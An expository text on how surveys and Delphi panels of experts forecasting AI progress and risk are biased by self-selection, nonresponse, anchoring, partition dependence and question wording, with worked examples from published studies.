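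A low response rate biases a survey's average only if the people who answer differ, on average, from those who do not. The gap between the respondents' average and the average of everyone invited equals the share who did not answer, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages. If the groups differ by 20 points, the result is 18 points off at a 10% response rate and 7 points off at 65%. So it is important to know whether people's opinions affect their decision to answer.

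### Where self-selection happens

Self-selection is distortion that arises because people choose whether to enter a field, attend a workshop or answer a survey. It can affect a survey of researchers when people choose their field, when organisers choose whom to invite, when invitees decide whether to accept, and when respondents decide what to rate.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) provides good evidence on how the choice of field affects survey answers. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and what would happen next.

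| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Even chance of such machines by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after (median) | Chance of an extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
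| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The groups' median dates are within ten years of one another, but their views on the consequences are much further apart. The AGI group gave an extremely bad outcome four times the probability that the Greek group did. The groups disagreed even more about whole-brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors listed among the approaches that might contribute most. A roadmap author who consulted only one of these groups would have concluded that emulation was either a leading candidate or not worth covering.

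Nonresponse could in principle explain that gap, because the worst-case ranges for emulation overlap, at 30% to 65% in the AGI group and 0% to 71% among the most cited authors. But for the groups to agree, about 30 or more of the 71 authors who did not respond would have to favour a method that none of the 29 respondents chose. A much more likely explanation is that people who believe in building general intelligence go to conferences about it.

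Field (2025) found a similar difference by occupation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was 1.57 among AI safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. However, all nine averages that Field reports for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

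Organisers then choose whom to invite, often from lists that reflect these earlier choices. O'Brien and colleagues looked for people who had published on each area, so they were unlikely to invite a researcher who had spent a year on a method, decided it was hopeless and published nothing. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) examines what experts think about using research on people to make AI safer and more ethical. The researchers recruited conference attendees and their own professional contacts, and they acknowledge that the people who volunteered for interviews probably already favoured such research.

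Who responds to a survey can shift its result even when the invitation list is reasonable. AGI conference attendees were 20% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited but gave 42% of the answers, because they replied at more than six times the rate of the Greek association. Respondents as a whole put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 18%. Weighting each group by the number invited would lower this to about 12%. This correction assumes that the people in each group who did not answer agree with those who did, so it accounts only for differences between groups.

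At least one person refused because of the subject. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote at the theory conference, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He added that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom had expected this problem, and their invitation to the most cited authors urged people to respond especially if they thought the exercise futile.

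To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random, 11 from the theory conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level machines earlier than their group had, by both the mean and the median. The person from the theory conference put a 50% chance at a date 9 years earlier than that group's mean but 55 years later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but said the sample was too small for confidence. If Dreyfus is any guide, the 25 who still did not answer are the people whose views would be most informative.

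In a larger check, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who had answered their survey with 589 who had not. People working in industry were only 61% as likely to answer as the average person invited, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Most of the traits they compared had little connection with respondents' forecasts, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Enthusiasts therefore did not dominate the survey. But people's opinions of AI may have affected whether they answered in ways that public records don't show.

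There is direct evidence, though not from experts, that opinions can matter to who takes part in a survey. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports a survey that asked people whether they would join a survey panel made up of humans and AI systems. Those who said they probably would had a more positive attitude to AI than those who said they probably would not (3.63 against 3.13 on average), but the two groups did not differ in education. These are stated intentions, and the invitation involved AI. However, an expert invited to help set priorities for AI safety also learns the subject before deciding whether to take part.

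Finally, respondents choose what to rate. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate areas they knew, which kept out uninformed guesses but meant that specialists largely judged their own fields. The survey's introduction also mentioned that the results would help inform funding. Because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not check whether people favoured their own research. They hoped that asking everybody to rate familiar areas would at least spread the bias evenly. If it did, the order of the areas would be roughly right, and only the overall optimism, including the 52 out of 53, would be inflated.

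The ratings suggest that some specialists were less generous than others. The three people who rated research on how training algorithms find good solutions, in the category on understanding deep learning, gave it 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability, the lowest score of all. The 12 people who rated the construction of AI systems with provable safety guarantees disagreed sharply. The variance was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, which on a scale from 1 to 5 means that many answers were near both ends. Bias is therefore probably uneven across fields, since some seem to contain harsher critics of their own work than others.

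A low tractability rating can also reflect self-interest. Access controls for AI models scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. The raters may have doubted that the problem was soluble or thought that $10 million was too little. O'Brien and colleagues lean towards the second reading and recommend larger, longer programmes for such areas. A security specialist hoping for a bigger grant could have given the same ratings.

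### Sceptics select themselves too

Doubters also choose their careers and which surveys to answer, so self-selection is not a reason to discount only the enthusiasts' answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a paper about the audience of a talk at Harvard, points out that career choice could bias AI researchers' estimates of danger downwards. Someone who thinks AI could end civilisation has a reason not to make a career of building it.

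In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI that could feel and perceive. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of the researchers. The researchers may be less worried because they know more, or because worried people chose other jobs. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

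The 0% figure for whole-brain emulation needs the same caution. The most cited AI authors had mostly built their reputations on other methods, so they had reasons of their own to think those methods mattered more. Treating them as neutral and the AGI attendees as biased would assume that one side's starting point is correct.

Expertise is also hard to separate from belief, because few people spend years on a method they expect to fail. Excluding people who believe in a method would leave the judgement to those who have never tried it and don't know why earlier attempts failed.

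Field's survey bears on whether knowledge or selection drives opinion. Respondents rated how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, and those who gave higher ratings tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

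The evidence for that is thin, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals such as self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also be the cause of the familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The same problem affects the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues could not say how much of the gap came from better understanding and how much from worried people thinking about the subject more.

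Field also ran an experiment that comes closer to an answer. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that the passages had caused the change. The passages took only a few minutes to read, so the result does not refute Field's explanation, but it makes it harder to believe that explaining the terms to sceptics would immediately change their minds.

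Answers that vary little between groups of respondents are useful for a roadmap. In Field's survey, safety researchers, academics and people in industry all tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (4.71, 3.95 and 3.71), and to reject the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (2.14, 2.29 and 1.86). Selection into an occupation cannot easily explain a view that all three groups share, but all three could still be missing people who ignored the survey email.

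### What organisers can do

Dreksler and colleagues took more precautions than most. They randomly selected 10,550 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, offered each the equivalent of $50, and sent a neutral invitation that gave no hint of the topic beyond AI. Of the 9,407 people who received it, 6.2% answered. Random selection kept the organisers from influencing who was invited, but the people invited still chose whether to answer. The neutral wording probably helped more than the low response rate suggests. People who didn't know the survey was about machine consciousness could not decline because they thought the subject was silly.

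Paying respondents gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to take part. Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one of two pilot groups, then extended the offer to everybody because the paid group had responded at a substantially higher rate. Researchers in industry still responded less often than those in academia, perhaps because $50 means less to a well-paid engineer. This is a problem for a feasibility roadmap, since company researchers may have unpublished knowledge of what works at large scale.

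Organisers with little money would do better to spend it on following up a few non-respondents than on sending more invitations. In a hypothetical follow-up to O'Brien and colleagues' survey, suppose they choose 50 of the 462 non-respondents at random and pay or press them until 40 answer, and 30 of the 40 name an area that is both important and tractable. The share for all 50 would then be between 60% and 80%, depending on how the other ten would have answered. If the 50 are typical of the 462, the worst-case range for everyone invited shrinks from 10–99.8% to about 64–82%, before allowing for sampling error. Müller and Bostrom were right to follow up 28 non-respondents, but only three answered, and the method needs answers from most of the follow-up group.

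Random sampling also needs a list to sample from. For AI as a whole, a list of conference authors will do. Brain emulation is such a small field that an organiser could write to everyone in it. But a list of people in the field would include hardly anyone who thinks brain emulation is hopeless, and following up with people who don't reply wouldn't add them.

In small fields, organisers have to invite sceptics deliberately: people who left, people who have published criticisms, and specialists in neighbouring subjects who chose not to join. Because organisers choose how many sceptics to invite, pooling all the answers would make the average depend on that choice. It is better to report the two groups separately, as Müller and Bostrom did with their four groups. Readers can then see, for example, that the median estimate of a method's chance of success is 60% among people who work on it and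 15% among those who left.

Reporting each rater's stake would also help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask respondents for their areas of expertise and use them in the analysis. Respondents could also indicate anonymously whether they would expect to apply for the $10 million. Organisers could ask everyone to rate one category from their own area and one assigned at random, which would take about ten more minutes. Each area would then have ratings from insiders and outsiders. Insiders may rate an area higher because they know more about it, so the gap would not measure bias alone. But an area that outsiders also rate highly would have a much better claim to first place than one that three of its own specialists had each given 5.

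## Experiments on wording and on the options offered

Asking outsiders as well as insiders changes who answers, but both groups still answer the question the organisers wrote, and small changes to a question can change the answers a lot. Researchers measure this effect by randomly giving people different versions of the same question. Because the groups are alike on average, a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

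### Numbers already on the table

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number or option they have already been shown. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants, and it stopped at 10 for one group and at 65 for another. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

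Murray and colleagues showed their cybersecurity specialists figures that were not random, so the specialists had good reason to take them seriously. Adjusting an estimate towards a well-founded number may even improve it. But a reader cannot tell how much of the answer comes from the specialist and how much from the organisers.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested two ways of asking about the same uncertainty. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named a value that they thought the truth had a 10% chance of lying beyond. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds against the truth lying beyond them. If the format made no difference, the second group should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1.

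Neither group was well calibrated. The first group named values that were not extreme enough, since outcomes it had given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, since events it gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time. Organisers of AI surveys have to choose between the same two formats, asking either for the year that matches a given probability or for the probability that matches a given year.

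### Spreading probability over the options

Partition dependence is the tendency to spread probability evenly over whatever categories a question lists. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, demonstrated it in five studies. In one, business students estimated the chance that Wharton would come first in the next *Business Week* ranking of business schools. One group divided 100% among six options: Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford, Wharton, and none of these. Another group had two options, Wharton or any other school, with the same four rivals named in the second. The median chance given to Wharton was 30% with six options and 60% with two.

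Fox and Clemen suggest that partition dependence is a form of anchoring, in which people start by giving every listed option an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) described patients to physicians, who gave a set of possible diagnoses a higher total probability when the diagnoses were listed separately than when they were grouped into one category.

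A question can have this effect without listing any options. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, and the second suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans. Most of the effects on stated probabilities appeared again but were weaker than in the original experiments. An experiment in which people chose whether to take a risky bet did not give a consistent result.

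Questions about research methods can differ in the same way. An expert asked "Will interpretability be the method that works?" may start from 50%, while an expert asked "Which of these seven methods will work?" may start from about 14% for interpretability.

### A formula for the pull

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treat a stated probability as a mixture of the person's belief and an even split. In its simplest form:

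reported probability = *w* × (1/*N*) + (1 − *w*) × belief

Here *N* is the number of listed categories, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards an even split. Suppose *w* is 0.25 and a panel rates a danger on a five-level scale of harm. An expert who thinks the worst level is impossible reports a probability of 0.25 × 1/5 + 0.75 × 0, or 5%, for that level. If the question offers only two categories, the worst level and everything else, the same expert reports 12.5%.

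| Belief that the worst level will occur | Reported with five categories | Reported with two categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 13.25% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 50% |

The pull distorts small probabilities most. If the worst level means a million deaths, an expert who thinks it impossible still adds 50,000 expected deaths to the panel's estimate. The pull also hides disagreement. One expert in the table thinks the worst level ten times as likely as another does (10% against 1%), but with five categories their reports differ by a factor of only about two. A larger panel does not help, because the list raises everyone's small probabilities.

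The value 0.25 is only an illustration, and the size of the pull varies a lot. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin asked people how often ten flips of a fair coin produce no heads. The correct answer is about 0.1%. Among 104 adults, the average answer was 6.1% when "no heads" was one of eleven outcomes listed together, and 18% when it appeared alone on a page. Among 308 undergraduates, the averages were 2.2% and 4.3%. Treating the single-outcome page as a two-way question and solving the formula for each group gives a *w* of about 0.29 for the adults and 0.05 for the undergraduates.

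The formula is also only an approximation. Fitting it to the Wharton medians would require a *w* of 0.9 and an impossible belief of 150%. Correcting for the pull does not make people's estimates accurate either. In the coin experiment, the corrected estimates for the chance of no heads were still about 5% for the adults and about 2% for the undergraduates, many times the true figure.

### "What year?" or "what probability?"

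Grace and colleagues tested the effect of question wording in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Their paper came out in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still called this the most recent large expert survey.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of two formats for every question about dates. Half gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for the main question). They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

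The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, in about 2040, while people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also found later dates with the probability format. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which gave 2047. If they had asked everybody for years, the headline date would have been about seven years earlier.

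The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys (from 2060 to 2047), which the paper's abstract highlights. The change is still good evidence that opinion moved, because Grace and colleagues mixed the formats in the same way in both years, but the date itself is much less reliable.

The experiment with the 24 quantities does not fully explain the gap. A tendency to answer near 50% raises low probabilities and lowers high ones, so it would flatten a person's curve without necessarily delaying its midpoint. The printed horizons may also have anchored the answers, since a respondent who reads "10, 20 and 40 years" may infer that the organisers consider 40 years a reasonable wait.

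### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues found a much larger gap when they asked a second question: when would machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers (full automation of labour)? The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys.

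The questions also differed in other ways, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of one phrase. The 774 people who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

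Some respondents may also have read the occupations question as asking when employers would actually replace workers, even though both definitions said "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues made the same mistake when they summarised the survey, describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If researchers misread the instruction, some respondents probably did too.

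The answers to the two questions are closer for early dates. Respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. The choice of wording therefore shifts the date by ten years for a planner preparing for an early arrival, and by 69 years for one planning around the median.

### Naming a cause

Grace and colleagues also varied the wording of a question about extinction. In one version, 1,321 people estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In another, 661 people estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the median estimate was 10% for the second event and 5% for the first, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%.

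The medians exaggerate the difference, because many people round to 5% or 10%, but the 2022 survey found the same pattern. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Similarly, experiments on partition dependence often find that people give an event a higher probability when its parts are listed separately. An author who asks about one specific route to disaster, and then adds an estimate for "all other routes", will probably get a higher total than a single question would give.

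### Percentages and odds

The largest recorded wording effect on estimates of AI risk comes from changing the answer scale. Karger and colleagues (2023), at the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%.

In a follow-up with the same sample, the researchers first showed respondents ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn's chance of becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than 2%.

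The follow-up introduced both a new scale and a set of examples, mostly of very small probabilities, so it is not clear which change mattered more. In experiments with everyday hazards, people's estimates differ a lot depending on whether they answer "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", which suggests that the scale alone has a strong effect. Neither version is neutral, since percentages encourage answers between 1 and 99, while a list that runs from a coin toss down to becoming president encourages very small numbers.

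Karger and colleagues did not run the comparison on experts. In their study, domain experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI, and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) gave 0.38%. Staff at the institute expected the effect to be weaker in both groups, because many experts had already settled on a view and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. Grace and colleagues similarly thought that AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them. These guesses are reasonable, but the effect is so large that even if it were a thousand times weaker among experts, it would still turn 3% into 1 in 20,000. Until somebody tests experts with both scales, a planner should not rely on the difference between 3% and 0.3%, or treat 3% as a measurement of how likely experts think extinction is.

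### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

Organisers sometimes misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from specialists. In 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But the panellists had answered a different question. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), they were asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match at the end of 2030.

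In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal credits Yarrow Bouchard with noticing the problem and explains why it matters. The question asked for a share of votes, but the published text described the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and a footnote described them as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid".

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Because the institute scored answers by squared error, 36% is the expert's best answer, even though the expert expects the real share to be either 90% or 20%. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%.

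The calculation also works in reverse. An expert with the same view of the panel who answers 23% must believe the chance of rapid progress is only about 4%. If the expert instead expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it happens and 5% when it does not, an answer of 23% implies a chance of about 28%. Converting a share of votes into a probability therefore requires knowing how each expert expects the other panellists to vote in either case.

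Many panellists probably did not do this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what panellists were being asked. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it. Some answers may therefore be the probabilities that the institute first reported, but nobody can tell which ones.

The institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended asking experts to forecast the panel's votes, because it can count those votes and score the forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger added that forecasting the group's choice separates the panel's view from that of a stubborn member who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect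 the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

titotal accepts that scoring is valuable and that one question out of 18 does not undermine the report, but replies that one number cannot separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. An expert who answers 50% may expect rapid progress to be as likely as not, or may think the panel votes at random. titotal's remedy is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, and then to add questions about the panel's votes that the institute can score. This costs panellists a few more minutes and gives roadmap authors the number they want.

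*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* raises a separate objection, that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. Panellists who expected less than that had to choose "slow", so the results could not distinguish people who expected slow progress from people who expected almost none. The objection holds even if progress turns out to be faster than in any of the scenarios.

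### What a menu does to a roadmap

The eleven-level scale from the Oxford workshop had the same limitation, since it had no row for someone who thought that no level would be enough. If the organisers had asked for probabilities, the number of rows would have mattered too. For example, an expert with *w* at 0.25 might be sure that nothing finer than level 6 is necessary. If the options were level 4, level 5, level 6 and "level 7 or finer", that expert would report 6.25% for the last. If the organisers listed all eleven levels, the expert would report 11.4% for the five finest together, nearly doubling the estimated risk that emulation needs vastly more computing.

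The research-priorities survey by O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to rate each area, not to divide 100% among the areas, so the formula does not apply to it directly. The list of areas still limited the outcome. Respondents proposed 16 further directions, but none of these could reach the top 15 because the other respondents had no chance to rate them. How the organisers divided the field also affects how many places a topic can take. Nine of the top 15 areas were about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. If the list had merged these into three broader areas, the same opinions could have produced a top 15 that looked far more varied.

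Asking people to divide a budget would probably bring back the even split. Fox and Rottenstreich suggested that the same habit may explain why people spread their savings evenly over the funds a pension plan offers. Ding and Feldman cite a study by Feng and colleagues in which experienced recruiters chose applicants who were more varied in whichever trait the organisers had used to group them, such as nationality or university. If a funder lists six kinds of evaluation research and one kind of brain emulation, the panel's budget may well favour evaluation as a result.

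### Which remedies work

Asking an open question first gets the expert's own number before any other number can influence it. Organisers can also use this order to build a list of options. LEAP's organisers, for example, asked panellists to describe AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into options for a later round. This gives the panel some control over the options, but it still drops rare suggestions, which may be the good ones in a young field.

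Open answers are less helpful for probabilities. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared a blank box with a visual scale from 0% to 100% in questions about health. People with the blank box answered 0%, 50% or 100% more often, especially if they were not good with numbers, and answers on the visual scale seemed slightly more valid. But nobody can mark the difference between 0.1% and 0.001% on a line from 0% to 100%, so the visual scale does not suit questions about rare disasters.

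Randomising the order of questions addresses a different problem, the influence of earlier answers on later ones. *Partition dependence and carryover biases*, a study of experts' probability estimates, models each answer as a mixture of the expert's belief, an even split across the options, and anchors left by earlier answers. Both the order of the questions and whether they appeared on the same page changed the amount of bias, and anchoring persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires. Giving each expert a random order prevents one sequence from biasing the whole panel in the same way, but each expert's earlier answers still influence the later ones. Randomisation would have been useful in the survey of AI researchers, where everyone who estimated full automation had thought about particular occupations first.

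Elicitors often ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. They do this because Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from their best guess and adjust too little, which makes their ranges too narrow. In most of the studies they reviewed, the truth fell outside people's 98% ranges about 30% of the time. This shows that the problem is common, but not that asking for the range first fixes it. The change takes no extra effort, and an organiser can test its effect on the ranges by asking half the experts for their best guess first and comparing the widths of the two groups' ranges.

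Splitting the sample is the best-supported remedy, though it reveals a wording effect without removing it. Because Grace and colleagues asked the question in two ways, they could report that the median date was uncertain by at least 17 years. Applying the formula to a split sample can sometimes also correct for the effect. If experts shown five categories give the worst level 5%, and a matched group shown two categories gives it 12.5%, the 7.5-point difference equals *w* × (1/2 − 1/5), so *w* is 0.25 and the underlying belief is zero.

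An organiser can also reduce the pull without estimating *w*. When every question has two possible answers, each report contains the same *w*/2, and subtracting one report from another cancels it. Suppose an expert with a *w* of 0.25 believes a method has a 4% chance of working by 2030, 12% by 2035 and 28% by 2040. The reports are 15.5%, 21.5% and 33.5%. The reported chance rises by 6 points and then by 12, while the believed rises are 8 and 16. The reported rises are too small, but they correctly show that the expert thinks success is twice as likely in the second period as in the first. Clemen and Ulu base their correction on a related property, which they call interior additivity, and report preliminary evidence that the correction reduces partition dependence.

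Most roadmap panels are too small to split into groups to compare wordings. With nine specialists, as in the ransomware study, a difference between a group of four and a group of five could easily be chance. An organiser can instead ask each expert for the year by which success has an even chance and, some weeks later, for the probability of success by that year. An expert who first says 2040 and then gives 30% for 2040 has to decide which answer to keep, and the reasons for that choice may be more useful to the roadmap than either number.

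## Delphi panels

The Delphi method can reveal conflicts between the answers of a group, just as asking one expert twice can reveal a conflict between the two answers. Panel members answer privately, see the group's answers and often the reasons for them, and may then revise their own.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the Delphi method at RAND in 1953. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Companies soon began using it to forecast technology. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) guessed that organisations had recently finished, begun or planned well over a hundred Delphi studies.

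### How a panel works

A typical panel runs like this:

1. The organisers recruit people who know different parts of the problem. In the classical version, an open first round lets the panel name the issues, and the organisers turn these into a questionnaire. Most organisers now skip this and write the questions themselves.
2. Each member answers alone, and nobody on the panel learns who gave which answer.
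3. The organisers send everyone a summary, usually the median and the quartiles (the values that bound the middle half of the answers). Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, the same Olaf Helmer, invited members outside the middle half to defend their answers or reconsider them.
4. Members answer again, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing much.
5. The organisers take the median or mean of the final answers, and every member counts equally.

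Dalkey designed these features to counter the faults of ordinary meetings. The person who talks most has the most influence, though how much people talk has very little to do with what they know. Much of the discussion serves members' own interests rather than the problem, and people bend towards the majority. Anonymity weakens the influence of dominant people and lets members change their minds without losing face. The written summary keeps out irrelevant talk. Averaging the final answers lets a dissenter's answer count, so nobody has to agree.

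A stopping rule prevents a panel's organisers from stopping at an answer they like or continuing until the dissenters give in. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend stopping when answers are stable, usually after three rounds. Stable answers can still be far apart, and if members have good grounds for different forecasts, more rounds would only press them into false agreement. Some members also drop out after each round. There is little evidence on the best number of rounds. One experiment found that estimates improved up to the fourth round, and another found that they improved up to the third and then got worse.

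### A panel that agrees on the wrong answer

In a hypothetical panel, seven experts estimate how many years a safety method needs before it works. The true answer is 20, but none of them knows it. After each round, the organisers report only the median, and each expert moves their estimate halfway towards it.

| Round | Answers (years) | Highest minus lowest | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
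| 1 | 4, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 | 28 | 8 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 20 | 14 | 8 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 7, 7, 7.5, 8, 9, 10, 14 | 7 | 8 | 8.9 |

By round 3, the spread has shrunk by three quarters, but the median is as wrong as before and the mean is worse. The range included the true answer in round 1 but no longer does. A planner who saw only round 3 would conclude that the experts were fairly sure.

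A panel's median changes only when an expert's answer moves across it. Suppose the expert who said 32 years had explained that the method depends on a component nobody can yet make. This convinces the two experts who said 6 and 8, who change their answers to 15 and 18, while the rest keep theirs. The answers are now 4, 4, 12, 15, 16, 18 and 32, so the median has risen from 8 to 15, much closer to the truth, but the range is still 28 years. This panel learned more than the other one, but it failed to converge as measured by the range, the usual test.

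### What the experiments found

Real panels do somewhat better than the one in the table. In 1968 Dalkey and colleagues paid students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to guess. They saw the median and quartiles of their group's guesses, then guessed again. Across the groups, 89 medians moved closer to the truth, 51 moved further away and 80 did not change, so 64% of the medians that moved improved. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time, but Dalkey called the improvement "not particularly impressive".

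Agreement grew much faster than accuracy. In the first round, the questions on which students disagreed most also had the largest average errors, so a wide spread of answers was a useful warning. In the second round, errors were larger for the same spread. A roadmap author who wants to know how uncertain a panel is should therefore look at the first round, before the members have seen one another's answers.

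Dalkey also worked out why medians improved. How far a student moved depended mostly on how far the first answer had been from the median, and only weakly on how far it had been from the truth. But students who kept their first answers had been more accurate than those who changed them, so the changes tended to bring the group average closer to the truth. This works only if people hold firm because they know more, and in a dispute over a safety method, some may hold firm because they have built careers on that method.

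Rowe and Wright reviewed the later research and counted 12 studies in which Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of independent answers, two with no substantial difference and two in which the panels were less accurate. Five of the 12 reported a significant improvement, though two of those may have used the same data. In the other seven, the advantage was too small to be significant, appeared only in some conditions, or appeared more often than not. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi panels were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two, and one study had mixed results.

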